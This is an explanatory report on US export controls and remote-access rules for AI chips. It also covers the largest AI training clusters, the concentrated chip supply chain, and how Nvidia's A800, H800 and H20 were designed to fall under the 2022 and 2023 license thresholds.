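# Export controls, compute-access rules and sovereignty over large AI training clusters

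## Large training clusters and the law that reaches them

Developers train advanced AI models on clusters of specialized chips, and the largest sites now hold hundreds of thousands of them. A few companies supply these chips, nearly always using US technology or equipment. That dependence gives the US government a say in who may build a large cluster, even abroad. Since October 2022 it has used export controls to keep the most capable chips from China. It has also tried, with several reversals, to extend those controls to data centers in third countries and to computing power ("compute") that Chinese companies rent remotely. Meanwhile, other governments have begun to pay for compute that they can govern themselves.

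### Why training takes a cluster

Training a model means feeding it data, measuring how far its outputs fall short, and adjusting its numerical parameters, called model weights, to make the next outputs slightly better. Training a large model takes too much arithmetic for a single chip. An Nvidia H100, an older AI chip that the field still uses as a unit of computing power, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that peak speed, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take one H100 about 3,200 years and a hundred thousand of them about twelve days. In practice it would take longer, because chips spend some of their time waiting for data and for one another.

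The network matters because chips have to wait for one another's results. Developers typically give each group of chips a different slice of the data. Each group computes its own correction to the weights, and the groups have to combine their corrections before the next step can start. The largest models also do not fit into one chip's memory, so developers spread a single model over many chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. The same number of chips scattered over a thousand offices would be a poor substitute for the cluster.

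The most advanced models need large clusters, so a government that controls the chips can regulate the spread of the models. US policy rests on this reasoning, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, explained in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). That rule would have set worldwide quotas on AI chips. The argument is strongest for the largest models and weaker for models a year or two behind the most advanced, which a developer can usually reproduce with far fewer chips.

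### The largest sites in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and its knowledge of how companies build them. It gives each site's IT power, which is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone; cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent. Because sites use different chips, it also converts their capacity into H100-equivalents, a unit that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* sets at the peak performance of one H100. In late November 2026 the five largest sites were these:

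| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (for Anthropic) | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (for OpenAI) | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The ranking changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, still lists New Carlisle first and puts Colossus 2 at 946 MW. By Epoch AI's count, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The power figures are rough, with about four in five falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

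Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, has the best public chip count of any site because SpaceX listed its processors in a filing for investors. The filing gives about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors in a first cluster, 110,000 of the newer GB300 in a second, and at least 220,000 more GB300s in the next expansion. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) concludes that the expansion was in place by mid-June, based on the site's cooling equipment and the gas turbines that power it from just across the state border in Mississippi. The site then had at least 440,000 chips and 946 MW of IT power, at an estimated capital cost of $35.8 billion, or roughly $81,000 per chip, including its share of the rest of the site. At the same cost per megawatt, the site as it stood in late November would have cost about $47 billion. It would hold some 580,000 chips if those added since June resemble the earlier ones. Epoch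 AI expects the site to reach 1,531 MW and a capital cost of $58 billion early in 2027.

The table is best read as an upper limit on what one training run could use in one place, because a data center is not always a single training cluster. Epoch AI's rule of thumb treats buildings less than 10 km apart as one site, whether or not a network joins them, and operators can divide a site among several users. Anthropic, the coding-tool company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, for example. According to the method notes for *Largest AI Data Center*, the dataset behind these rankings covered only about 26 percent of global AI capacity at the end of March 2026, although few of the missing sites are likely to be larger than the known ones.

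### Total processing performance

To write a rule about powerful chips, regulators need a measure that an exporter can work out from a data sheet. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP). The technical notes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) define it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

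added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions; one such step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, hence the 2, so that 2 × MacTOPS is normally just the operations figure on the data sheet. The bit length is that of the largest number going into the multiplication.

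An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 is also about 15,800, because multiplying by bit length offsets the speed a chip gains from working on shorter numbers. A hundred thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 1.58 billion.

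The notes also limit the choice of figures. If different bit lengths give different results, the highest result counts. Some chips can skip zeros in the data and are advertised with a higher "sparse" speed, but the formula uses only the dense speed. For the H100, the dense speed is half the advertised maximum.

Epoch AI equates the first 110,000 GB200s at Colossus 2 with 278,000 H100s, which implies that each GB200 performs about 5,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 5,000 by 8 gives a TPP of about 40,000 per chip. This is a minimum, since the chip might score higher at another bit length. At its late November size, Colossus 2 has a total TPP of over 23 billion.

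TPP measures only arithmetic performance, so chips crated in a warehouse have the same total TPP as those chips in a working cluster. BIS addresses part of this gap with other measures. It uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the relevant area of the chip in square millimeters, to catch small chips that a builder could combine. It also separately controls high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory mounted beside an AI chip to keep it supplied with data.

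### From statute to license

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which authorizes the President to regulate exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office, the act directs the President to work primarily through the Commerce Department. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under which Commerce keeps the list of controlled items, requires licenses and pursues violations.

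ECRA also exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the usual requirement to publish a draft and take comments before a rule takes effect. BIS relied on that exemption for its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which it filed on November 5 and put into effect on November 9. The exemption helps explain why the chip rules have changed so often and at such short notice.

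Suppose a distributor in Singapore wants to sell 1,000 H100s, made in Taiwan, to a data center company in Malaysia, and nothing in the deal crosses a US border.

The EAR cover US-made goods wherever they go. They also cover foreign-made goods with more than a minimal ("de minimis") share of US content, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. For AI chips, the most important provision is the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959 and brings foreign-made goods under US control if they were made with US technology or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* contains nine variants, covering subjects from satellites to Iran. The variant for advanced computing combines a test of the product with a test of its destination.

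The product test has two parts:

- The chip appears in the control-list entry for advanced chips, or matches that entry's performance figures.
- The chip is the direct product of specified technology or software subject to the EAR, or it comes from a plant in which some essential piece of equipment is itself the direct product of specified US technology or software. Testing equipment counts as essential.

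One such machine on the production line can therefore be enough, and almost every leading chip plant uses them. BIS at first covered only chips, loose or inside another product, that the seller knew were headed for China (which in US export rules includes Hong Kong) or Macau, but it has since extended the scope worldwide. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the BIS rule of November 19, 2026 on data centers serving Chinese customers left this worldwide scope in place. The Taiwanese-made H100s are thus subject to the EAR in Singapore, Malaysia and everywhere else. A separate variant covers a broad range of foreign-made items if the seller knows that they will go into a supercomputer in China.

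To determine whether a sale subject to the EAR needs a license, the seller looks up the chip on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a number, a technical description, the reasons for control, the destinations that require a license and any license exceptions, which are standing permissions for particular cases. The most powerful AI chips fall under entry 3A090.a. A TPP of 4,800 or more is one of the criteria that can place a chip there, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

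Whether a chip needs a license also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the chip rules refer repeatedly to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Since November 2026, advanced chips have needed a license to go to D:5, two other groups that BIS treats with caution, and five named countries, including Malaysia. Qualifying buyers with US headquarters are exempt in those five countries. Our distributor's customer is Malaysian, so the distributor has to apply for a license.

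A sale can require a license because of where the buyer's parent company is based, as well as where the goods are shipped. If the Malaysian company had a parent in China, the sale would have needed a license even before November, under a worldwide requirement that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in 2023. In guidance of May 31, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licenses for such buyers while it left the AI Diffusion Rule unenforced.

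An end-use control requires a license because of what someone will do with the item, and it usually depends on what the seller knows. Under the November 2026 rule, a seller needs a license, for any country, if it knows that the chips will serve a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s or 300 GB200s) to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. A seller would need a license, for example, if it knew that the Malaysian company planned to rent all 1,000 of its H100s to a Chinese developer.

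These duties still apply after resale. The regulations classify the shipment from Singapore to Malaysia as a re-export and a later handover inside Malaysia as an in-country transfer, and either can require a license.

BIS judges each license application under a review policy that the regulations set in advance for that kind of item and destination. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect a license unless something counts against the deal. Under case-by-case review, BIS presumes neither outcome. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the license unless the applicant persuades it otherwise, and the Congressional Research Service quotes lawyers who describe this as "effectively barring" the export.

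The policy for reviewing license applications can matter more than the license requirement itself. Before January 2026, applications to sell Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100, to China faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a license, but sales that had been almost entirely blocked could now be approved under certain conditions. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) required, among other things, that an independent laboratory test every shipment and that the buyer screen its customers to keep out unauthorized remote users.

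### Sale, operation and use

A government that wants to influence who trains advanced AI can regulate the sale of chips, the operation of data centers, or the use of computing power. Most of the controls described above were designed for sales. Chips are physical, they come from few suppliers, and a government can require sellers to check buyers before shipping. But a check before shipping doesn't cover what the buyer does with the chips a year later.

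The operator of a data center has ongoing access to the hardware and decides who gets an account. BIS has used the operator's need for chips as leverage. Since 2024, data centers in countries to which chip exports require a license have been able to apply for "validated end user" status, which lets them obtain controlled chips through a streamlined process if they accept security conditions. This leverage is presumably strongest while an operator is still expanding, because an operator that has all the chips it wants has less to lose.

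The use of chips is the hardest thing to control with export law, because a developer in Shanghai who rents H100s in Malaysia doesn't take delivery of any hardware. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, told Congress that controls on physical exports let China "access our tech through the cloud", according to the Associated Press article *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Lawler's bill to extend export controls to remote access has passed the House.

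The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the bureau's November rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on shipment. The rule regulates the rental of chips by requiring a license from whoever exports, re-exports or transfers them. The Chinese customer does not need to apply for one. Because an operator can give the same machines to a new customer in an afternoon, the rule also covers a change of use after export, even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale.

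## How AI chip supply came to rest on a few companies

Export controls on chips are easiest to run when there are few sellers to watch, and AI chips have few sellers at every stage of production. Nvidia designs the B300, the AI chip in the GB300 processors at Colossus 2, but owns no chip factory. It sends the design to TSMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers with machines from the Dutch company ASML, then mounts the finished silicon beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron.

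Nvidia's share in the table comes from *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's estimates. TSMC's share of manufacturing comes directly from Epoch AI, and the memory shares come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* for the second quarter of 2026.

| Step | Main suppliers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Nvidia has over 60% of AI computing power |
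| Manufacture on the most advanced processes | TSMC | About 90% of output |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Packages the leading AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and 18% |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | Sole maker |

### Nvidia and its software

Nvidia made graphics chips for video games long before it made AI chips. In 2007 it released CUDA, a programming platform that let people use those graphics chips for other kinds of calculation. In 2012 a neural network trained on two Nvidia gaming cards won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and researchers who wanted to repeat that success bought the same cards and learned CUDA.

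CUDA is free but runs only on Nvidia's chips. Most AI developers never write CUDA code directly and instead use frameworks such as PyTorch, which call many routines that engineers at Nvidia and elsewhere have tuned for each generation of Nvidia's hardware. A rival chip needs equivalent routines. If one is slow or missing, expensive hardware sits idle, so a cheaper chip can cost more per finished training run.

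Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the chips that researchers name in their papers. Mentions of AMD's chips rose from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026, but Nvidia remained far ahead, and mentions of Google's in-house chips, called TPUs, fell by 7 percent. The count reflects chip use at universities better than at the largest buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its TPUs. A company of Google's size can pay engineers to write the software its own models need to run on one family of chips, which is a much smaller job than matching Nvidia's CUDA for all users.

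Nvidia also sells the network that links the chips in a cluster, and faster links raise the cluster's output because its chips spend less time waiting. Nvidia's NVLink connects the chips within a rack, and the company acquired the links between racks when it bought Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, in 2020. Competition authorities have since looked into how Nvidia combines these products. Buyers have alternatives. In March, Broadcom, which also helps Google build its TPUs, began volume production of an Ethernet switch chip that moves 102.4 terabits per second. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), Nvidia's competing part was still months away.

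Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, but these chips rely on the same suppliers as Nvidia's. TSMC provides the wafers and packaging, and the same three companies provide the high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### TSMC and ASML

When TSMC began in 1987, it was unusual in making only chips that other companies had designed. Customers could hand over a design without helping a competitor, and TSMC could fill its factories ("fabs") with orders from all of them. These advantages mattered more as fabs became more expensive. Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing technology a process and give it a name such as 5nm or 3nm, which no longer corresponds to any one measurement on the chip. Each process cost more to develop than the last, and companies stopped developing the most advanced ones, including GlobalFoundries, a US-based rival that gave up on 7nm in 2018.

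TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, its executives said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Its nearest competitor, Samsung's contract manufacturing business, had quarterly revenue of $3.26 billion, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). At that rate, TSMC's investment this year will be more than four times the Samsung business's total revenue.

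Samsung earns large profits from memory chips, so a lack of money doesn't fully explain why it trails TSMC in contract manufacturing. A modern process has many hundreds of steps, and a small fault in one of them can ruin chips. Engineers find faults faster when more wafers pass through the line. This raises the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, and a higher yield attracts more customers, who bring more wafers. Intel and Samsung both had 2nm chips on the market early in 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026*, but the head start has brought Samsung little business so far. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts TSMC's share of the contract manufacturing market, across old and new processes, at 75 percent and Samsung's at 6 percent. It describes better 2nm yields as the key to Samsung's winning advanced orders.

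TSMC in turn depends on ASML for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project a chip's pattern onto the wafer with light of a very short wavelength. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. ASML and its suppliers, above all the German optics company Carl Zeiss, spent about two decades getting the technology to work in a factory. Intel, Samsung and TSMC helped pay for it by buying shares in ASML in 2012. The Japanese lithography companies Nikon and Canon never brought an EUV machine to market, and a new competitor would have to repeat ASML's work to share a market of well under a hundred machines a year.

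### Packaging, then memory, then wafers

The part in shortest supply has changed about once a year. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC's main packaging technique, CoWoS, places the processor and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used nearly all the CoWoS wafers TSMC could produce during that period.

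TSMC quickly expanded its packaging capacity, from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates based on analysts' figures. The company has since raised its target to 125,000, according to Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026). TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a projection that the shortfall will shrink from about 20 percent early in 2026 to about 10 percent by the end of the year.

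By then memory was the tighter limit. The three makers of HBM are also the largest remaining makers of ordinary computer memory (DRAM), a business in which price crashes bankrupted Germany's Qimonda in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012. AI chips use more HBM with each generation. The B300 carries 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 memory made up 63 percent of their component spending and the processor itself 13 or 14 percent.

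TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) reports that prices for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) dipped in 2026 and forecasts a sharp rise for 2027. By contrast, Counterpoint Research estimates that the DRAM market as a whole was almost five times its year-earlier size in the second quarter of 2026.

Advanced wafers limited supply less in 2025. The four designers used only about 12 percent of the wafers made on 3nm to 5nm processes, so when they needed more they could outbid makers of phones and PCs. They have less room to do so now that AI chips, including Nvidia's new Rubin generation, are moving to 3nm. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) describes how the largest technology companies were competing fiercely for 3nm capacity by April 2026. In June TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said customer demand "has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, *TSMC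 says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026). TSMC has raised wafer prices by more than 5 percent.

Limits on electricity do not seem to have held back chip sales, although they can delay a particular site. The gas turbines beside Colossus 2 are one way around a slow grid connection. In January TSMC told analysts that the big cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years earlier and that its own wafers were the main bottleneck, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC later sent a team to the United States to check on power and data center construction. In October it still put demand above supply and expected 2027 to be tighter, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026). TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors, but it would also be left with unused factories if it overestimated demand.

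### What money can change in two years

Money can solve a packaging shortage quickly. TSMC at least quadrupled its packaging capacity in two years, using a technique it already knew. Memory buyers can also shift between existing suppliers. SK Hynix's share of HBM fell from 64 to 50 percent in the year to mid-2026, while Samsung's rose from 15 to 33 percent. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including EUV machines.

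Leading-edge manufacturing takes much longer to establish. TSMC says that developing its next major process, building the capacity and reaching high volume takes five to seven years. TSMC already has the engineers, the customers and the previous process, so a newcomer would probably need a decade. A second maker of EUV machines would probably need at least as long. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that the company is discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build, but insists on running any such plant itself. Musk can pay for the building and the machines, but people who can run them at a high yield are harder to find.

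Chip design is moderately hard to replicate. Google and Amazon have shown that a rich buyer can design its own chips, although both have worked on it for about a decade. A country that loses access to Nvidia's designs can therefore hope to replace them sooner than it could replace TSMC's factories or ASML's machines, which is one reason US policy toward China targets chipmaking equipment as well as finished chips.

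### Who gets the scarce chips

TSMC allocates its capacity by planning years ahead with its customers and the cloud companies they supply, rather than by auction. This favors companies that can commit early and in bulk. *Masters of the Supply Chain*, an analysis by the consultancy Creative Strategies, reports that Nvidia has secured about 650,000 packaging wafers for 2026, roughly half of the expected total. Companies' shares of capacity can change. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports that Amazon's chip design unit won more 3nm capacity in 2026 as it prepared more AI chips for production, though Nvidia and Apple still dominated.

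Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic obtain almost all of their compute from cloud companies, and Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Most of the underlying sales figures are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

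Scarcity also affects export licensing. Exporters who want to sell H200s to China must show that the sale will not reduce the capacity available to US customers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* proposes checking this by converting chips into the components they use. For example, 100,000 H200s contain as much HBM as about 49,000 B300s. While memory makers are sold out, exporters probably could not meet the condition for newly made chips unless those chips use memory that US customers no longer want.

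### Moving production to Arizona

TSMC chose Phoenix for its first advanced US site in 2020 and has since raised its planned investment from $12 billion to $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) gives a total of 12 fabs and packaging plants. Only one makes chips so far, and it has produced 4nm-class chips in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix. Reaching volume production took nearly five years from groundbreaking, compared with about two for a typical fab in Taiwan, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona*.

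The second fab is also behind schedule. TSMC first planned to start 3nm production there in 2026 (TSMC, 2022) but now aims for the third quarter of 2027. The third fab should follow by the end of the decade. TSMC broke ground on a fifth on December 4, 2026, without giving a production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

It is hard to say how much of this is due to subsidies. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip manufacturing in the United States. TSMC and the Commerce Department announced proposed grants of up to $6.6 billion for the Arizona site, about a tenth of the $65 billion TSMC then planned to spend there. The company had picked Phoenix two years before the act passed, and it committed most of the planned investment later, in two rounds of $100 billion each. The Commerce Department credits the second round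 to a trade and investment deal that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026. TSMC emphasizes demand from its US customers, and Wei told analysts that the construction schedule would depend on the market. The grants may have made the first fabs easier to justify, but they can't account for much of the rest.

TSMC does not publish Arizona's share of its output, giving only a figure of "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. If the working fab makes 20,000 to 30,000 a month, its output would be between 7 and 11 percent of the 3.2 million to 3.5 million wafers that the world made on 3nm to 5nm processes. It would be about 2 percent at most of TSMC's total capacity, which was more than 17 million wafers in 2025, but most of those wafers are for older kinds of chip.

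TSMC expects to make about 30 percent of its 2nm and more advanced chips in the United States once it has built everything it plans in Arizona, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. It is also building 13 new fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, so most of the world's best chips will probably still come from Taiwan in the 2030s, even if every US project succeeds.

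### If Taiwan's output stopped

A blockade, a war or a severe earthquake could halt production in Taiwan, where TSMC has over 90 percent of its total capacity, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. As a rough estimate from the figures above, the world would lose about four-fifths of its supply of the most advanced wafers if TSMC makes 90 percent of them and Arizona accounts for 7 to 11 points of that. Epoch AI estimates that a processor leaves the fab about 16 weeks before the finished AI chip ships and enters packaging about 8 weeks before, so if the packaging plants stopped too, shipments would end in roughly two months.

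If Taiwan stopped making chips, existing clusters would keep running, but the world's AI compute would stop growing. It has been doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. After a year without new chips, the world would have about 70 percent less AI compute than it would otherwise have had, or 65 to 75 percent less if the doubling time is anywhere from six to eight months. This estimate assumes a complete halt, no retirement of old chips, and no supply from Samsung or Intel, which could make some chips once Nvidia adapted its designs to their processes. It also excludes the damage to everything else that depends on Taiwanese chips, from phones to cars, which in a war would probably be the larger economic loss.

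Arizona could do more in such an emergency than its small share suggests. The four big designers used about 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025, and a fab making 20,000 to 30,000 a month could cover 60 to 90 percent of that if its other customers gave up their supply. That would be a lot to give up, since Apple alone expects more than 100 million chips from Phoenix this year. The fab also cannot make the newest AI chips, which need 3nm. And the wafers would have nowhere to be packaged, because TSMC only started early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. Judging by how fast TSMC expanded packaging in Taiwan, investment could close the packaging gap soonest.

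## 2022 to 2024: limits on the chips themselves

Because so few companies design AI chips, the US government could begin its controls by contacting two of them, Nvidia and AMD. In August 2022 it told them they would need a license to sell their best AI chips to China. Nvidia warned investors that this put $400 million of quarterly sales at risk (Fortune, 2023). Several weeks of confusion followed, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. BIS then published general rules on October 7.

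### The two-part test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives mainly military reasons for the new limits. BIS wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design and test nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other weapons, to speed up military decisions, and to monitor its own citizens. Earlier controls had mostly applied to blacklisted companies and military users. BIS thought these were becoming less effective because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" removes the barriers between civilian research and the defense industry, so a seller can't easily tell who will use a product. The new chip controls therefore covered every buyer in China, with a presumption of denial for license applications.

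A chip needed a license if it met both of these conditions:

- **Connection speed:** it could exchange data with other chips, not counting ordinary working memory, at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more in total.
- **Processing power:** its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by their bit length, came to 4,800 or more. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second is exactly at this threshold.

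BIS seems to have based both thresholds on Nvidia's A100, then the leading AI chip. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its connections run at exactly 600 GB/s.

The test included connection speed because a chip with slow connections is poorly suited to a training cluster, however fast it is alone. Fortune describes chips with fast connections as uniquely suited to being networked in data centers. A test that required both a fast chip and fast connections could, in theory, restrict the chips used in training clusters without restricting most other fast chips.

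The rule also contained a limit on whole machines. Sellers needed a license if they knew that their chips would go into a Chinese "supercomputer", which BIS defined as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit performance, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and the volume is that of a hall about 20 meters square and 3 meters high.)

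According to government sources in the later CSIS report *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, officials expected the rule to leave Chinese customers with the V100, a much slower Nvidia chip from 2017. They assumed Nvidia would need the usual several years to design any new chip that stayed under one of the two thresholds.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia took about a month to respond with the A800, a version of the A100 with its connections slowed to 400 GB/s. Industry sources told CSIS that Nvidia slowed them by blowing tiny electrical fuses in the chip. Large chips often come out of the factory with small defects, so Nvidia builds in spare circuits and uses the fuses to switch off faulty parts. BIS's rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach 600 GB/s, but blowing a fuse is permanent. In a statement carried by The Express Tribune,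 Nvidia said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test.

The H800, a somewhat redesigned version of the newer H100, followed in 2023. Press reports put its connection speed at around 300 GB/s, though Nvidia declined to give the exact differences between the two chips, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent used the H800.

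Both chips kept the full processing power of the originals. A chip needed a license only if it reached both thresholds, so Nvidia had to bring its chips below just one. It cut the connection speed, because buyers could work around that more easily than a loss of processing power. Engineers can hide much of the delay from slow connections by having the chips calculate while data is in transit, or reduce it by sending less data.

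The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, equivalent to about two months on 2,000 chips. CSIS considers DeepSeek's models of that period broadly comparable to the best US models of mid-2024. It also finds the claim about H800s credible, because many of DeepSeek's techniques suit chips with slow connections. DeepSeek may have had other chips as well. SemiAnalysis has estimated that the company and its parent owned 10,000 H100s, which were never legal to sell to China.

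Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s, according to SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise*. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 2023, although that figure includes chips with little use in AI. Former officials told CSIS that the government knew by December 2022 that the rule wasn't having its intended effect. BIS changed the rule ten months later.

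### The revision of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed connection speed from the test. In its place BIS introduced TPP, a cleaner version of the old processing score, and performance density, or TPP per square millimeter. A chip falls under control 3A090 if it matches any row of this table:

| Control | TPP | Performance density |
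|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The density limit prevents designers from avoiding the license requirement simply by making chips smaller. Suppose a designer cuts an 800-square-millimeter chip with a TPP of 8,000 in half. Each half has a TPP of 4,000, under the 4,800 limit, but its density is still 10, above the 5.92 threshold, so it needs a license. The designer could lower the density by spreading the same circuits over more silicon, but that is expensive. Padding the chip with cheap silicon from an old process doesn't help, because the formula counts only the area of parts made with modern, three-dimensional transistors. Rhodium Group's *All In* points out that the threshold is just below the A100's density of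 6.04.

License applications to sell upper-tier data center chips (3A090.a) to China faced a presumption of denial. For the lower tier, exporters could use a license exception if they notified BIS before the first shipment to China, and BIS and other agencies then had 25 days to object. The most powerful consumer chips, with a TPP of 4,800 or more, qualified for the same exception. Weaker consumer chips were exempt from 3A090.

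BIS also extended the license requirement beyond China and Macau to three country groups, leaving out close allies. The added countries included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad. For most of the added countries it set a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. For an ordinary Saudi buyer, the rule mainly let BIS review the sale in advance.

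### Five chips, two tests

| Chip | TPP | Density | Connections (GB/s) | Caught in 2022? | Caught in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19 | About 300 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The H100 and H800 are far above 4,800 TPP, so their density does not matter. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the 2023 rule, is a closer case. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, below the 4,800 threshold in the table's first row. Its density of 2.9 is too low for the second row, which starts at 5.92, and the fourth, which starts at 3.2. The third row would apply at a TPP of 2,400, but the H20 falls short by 32 points, or 1.3 percent.

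Nvidia planned two smaller chips for China that came just as close to the limits, and SemiAnalysis described the company as "perfectly straddling the line". 3DTested's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed* lists the L20 with a density of 3.13, against the limit of 3.2, and the L2 with a TPP of 1,544, against the limit of 1,600.

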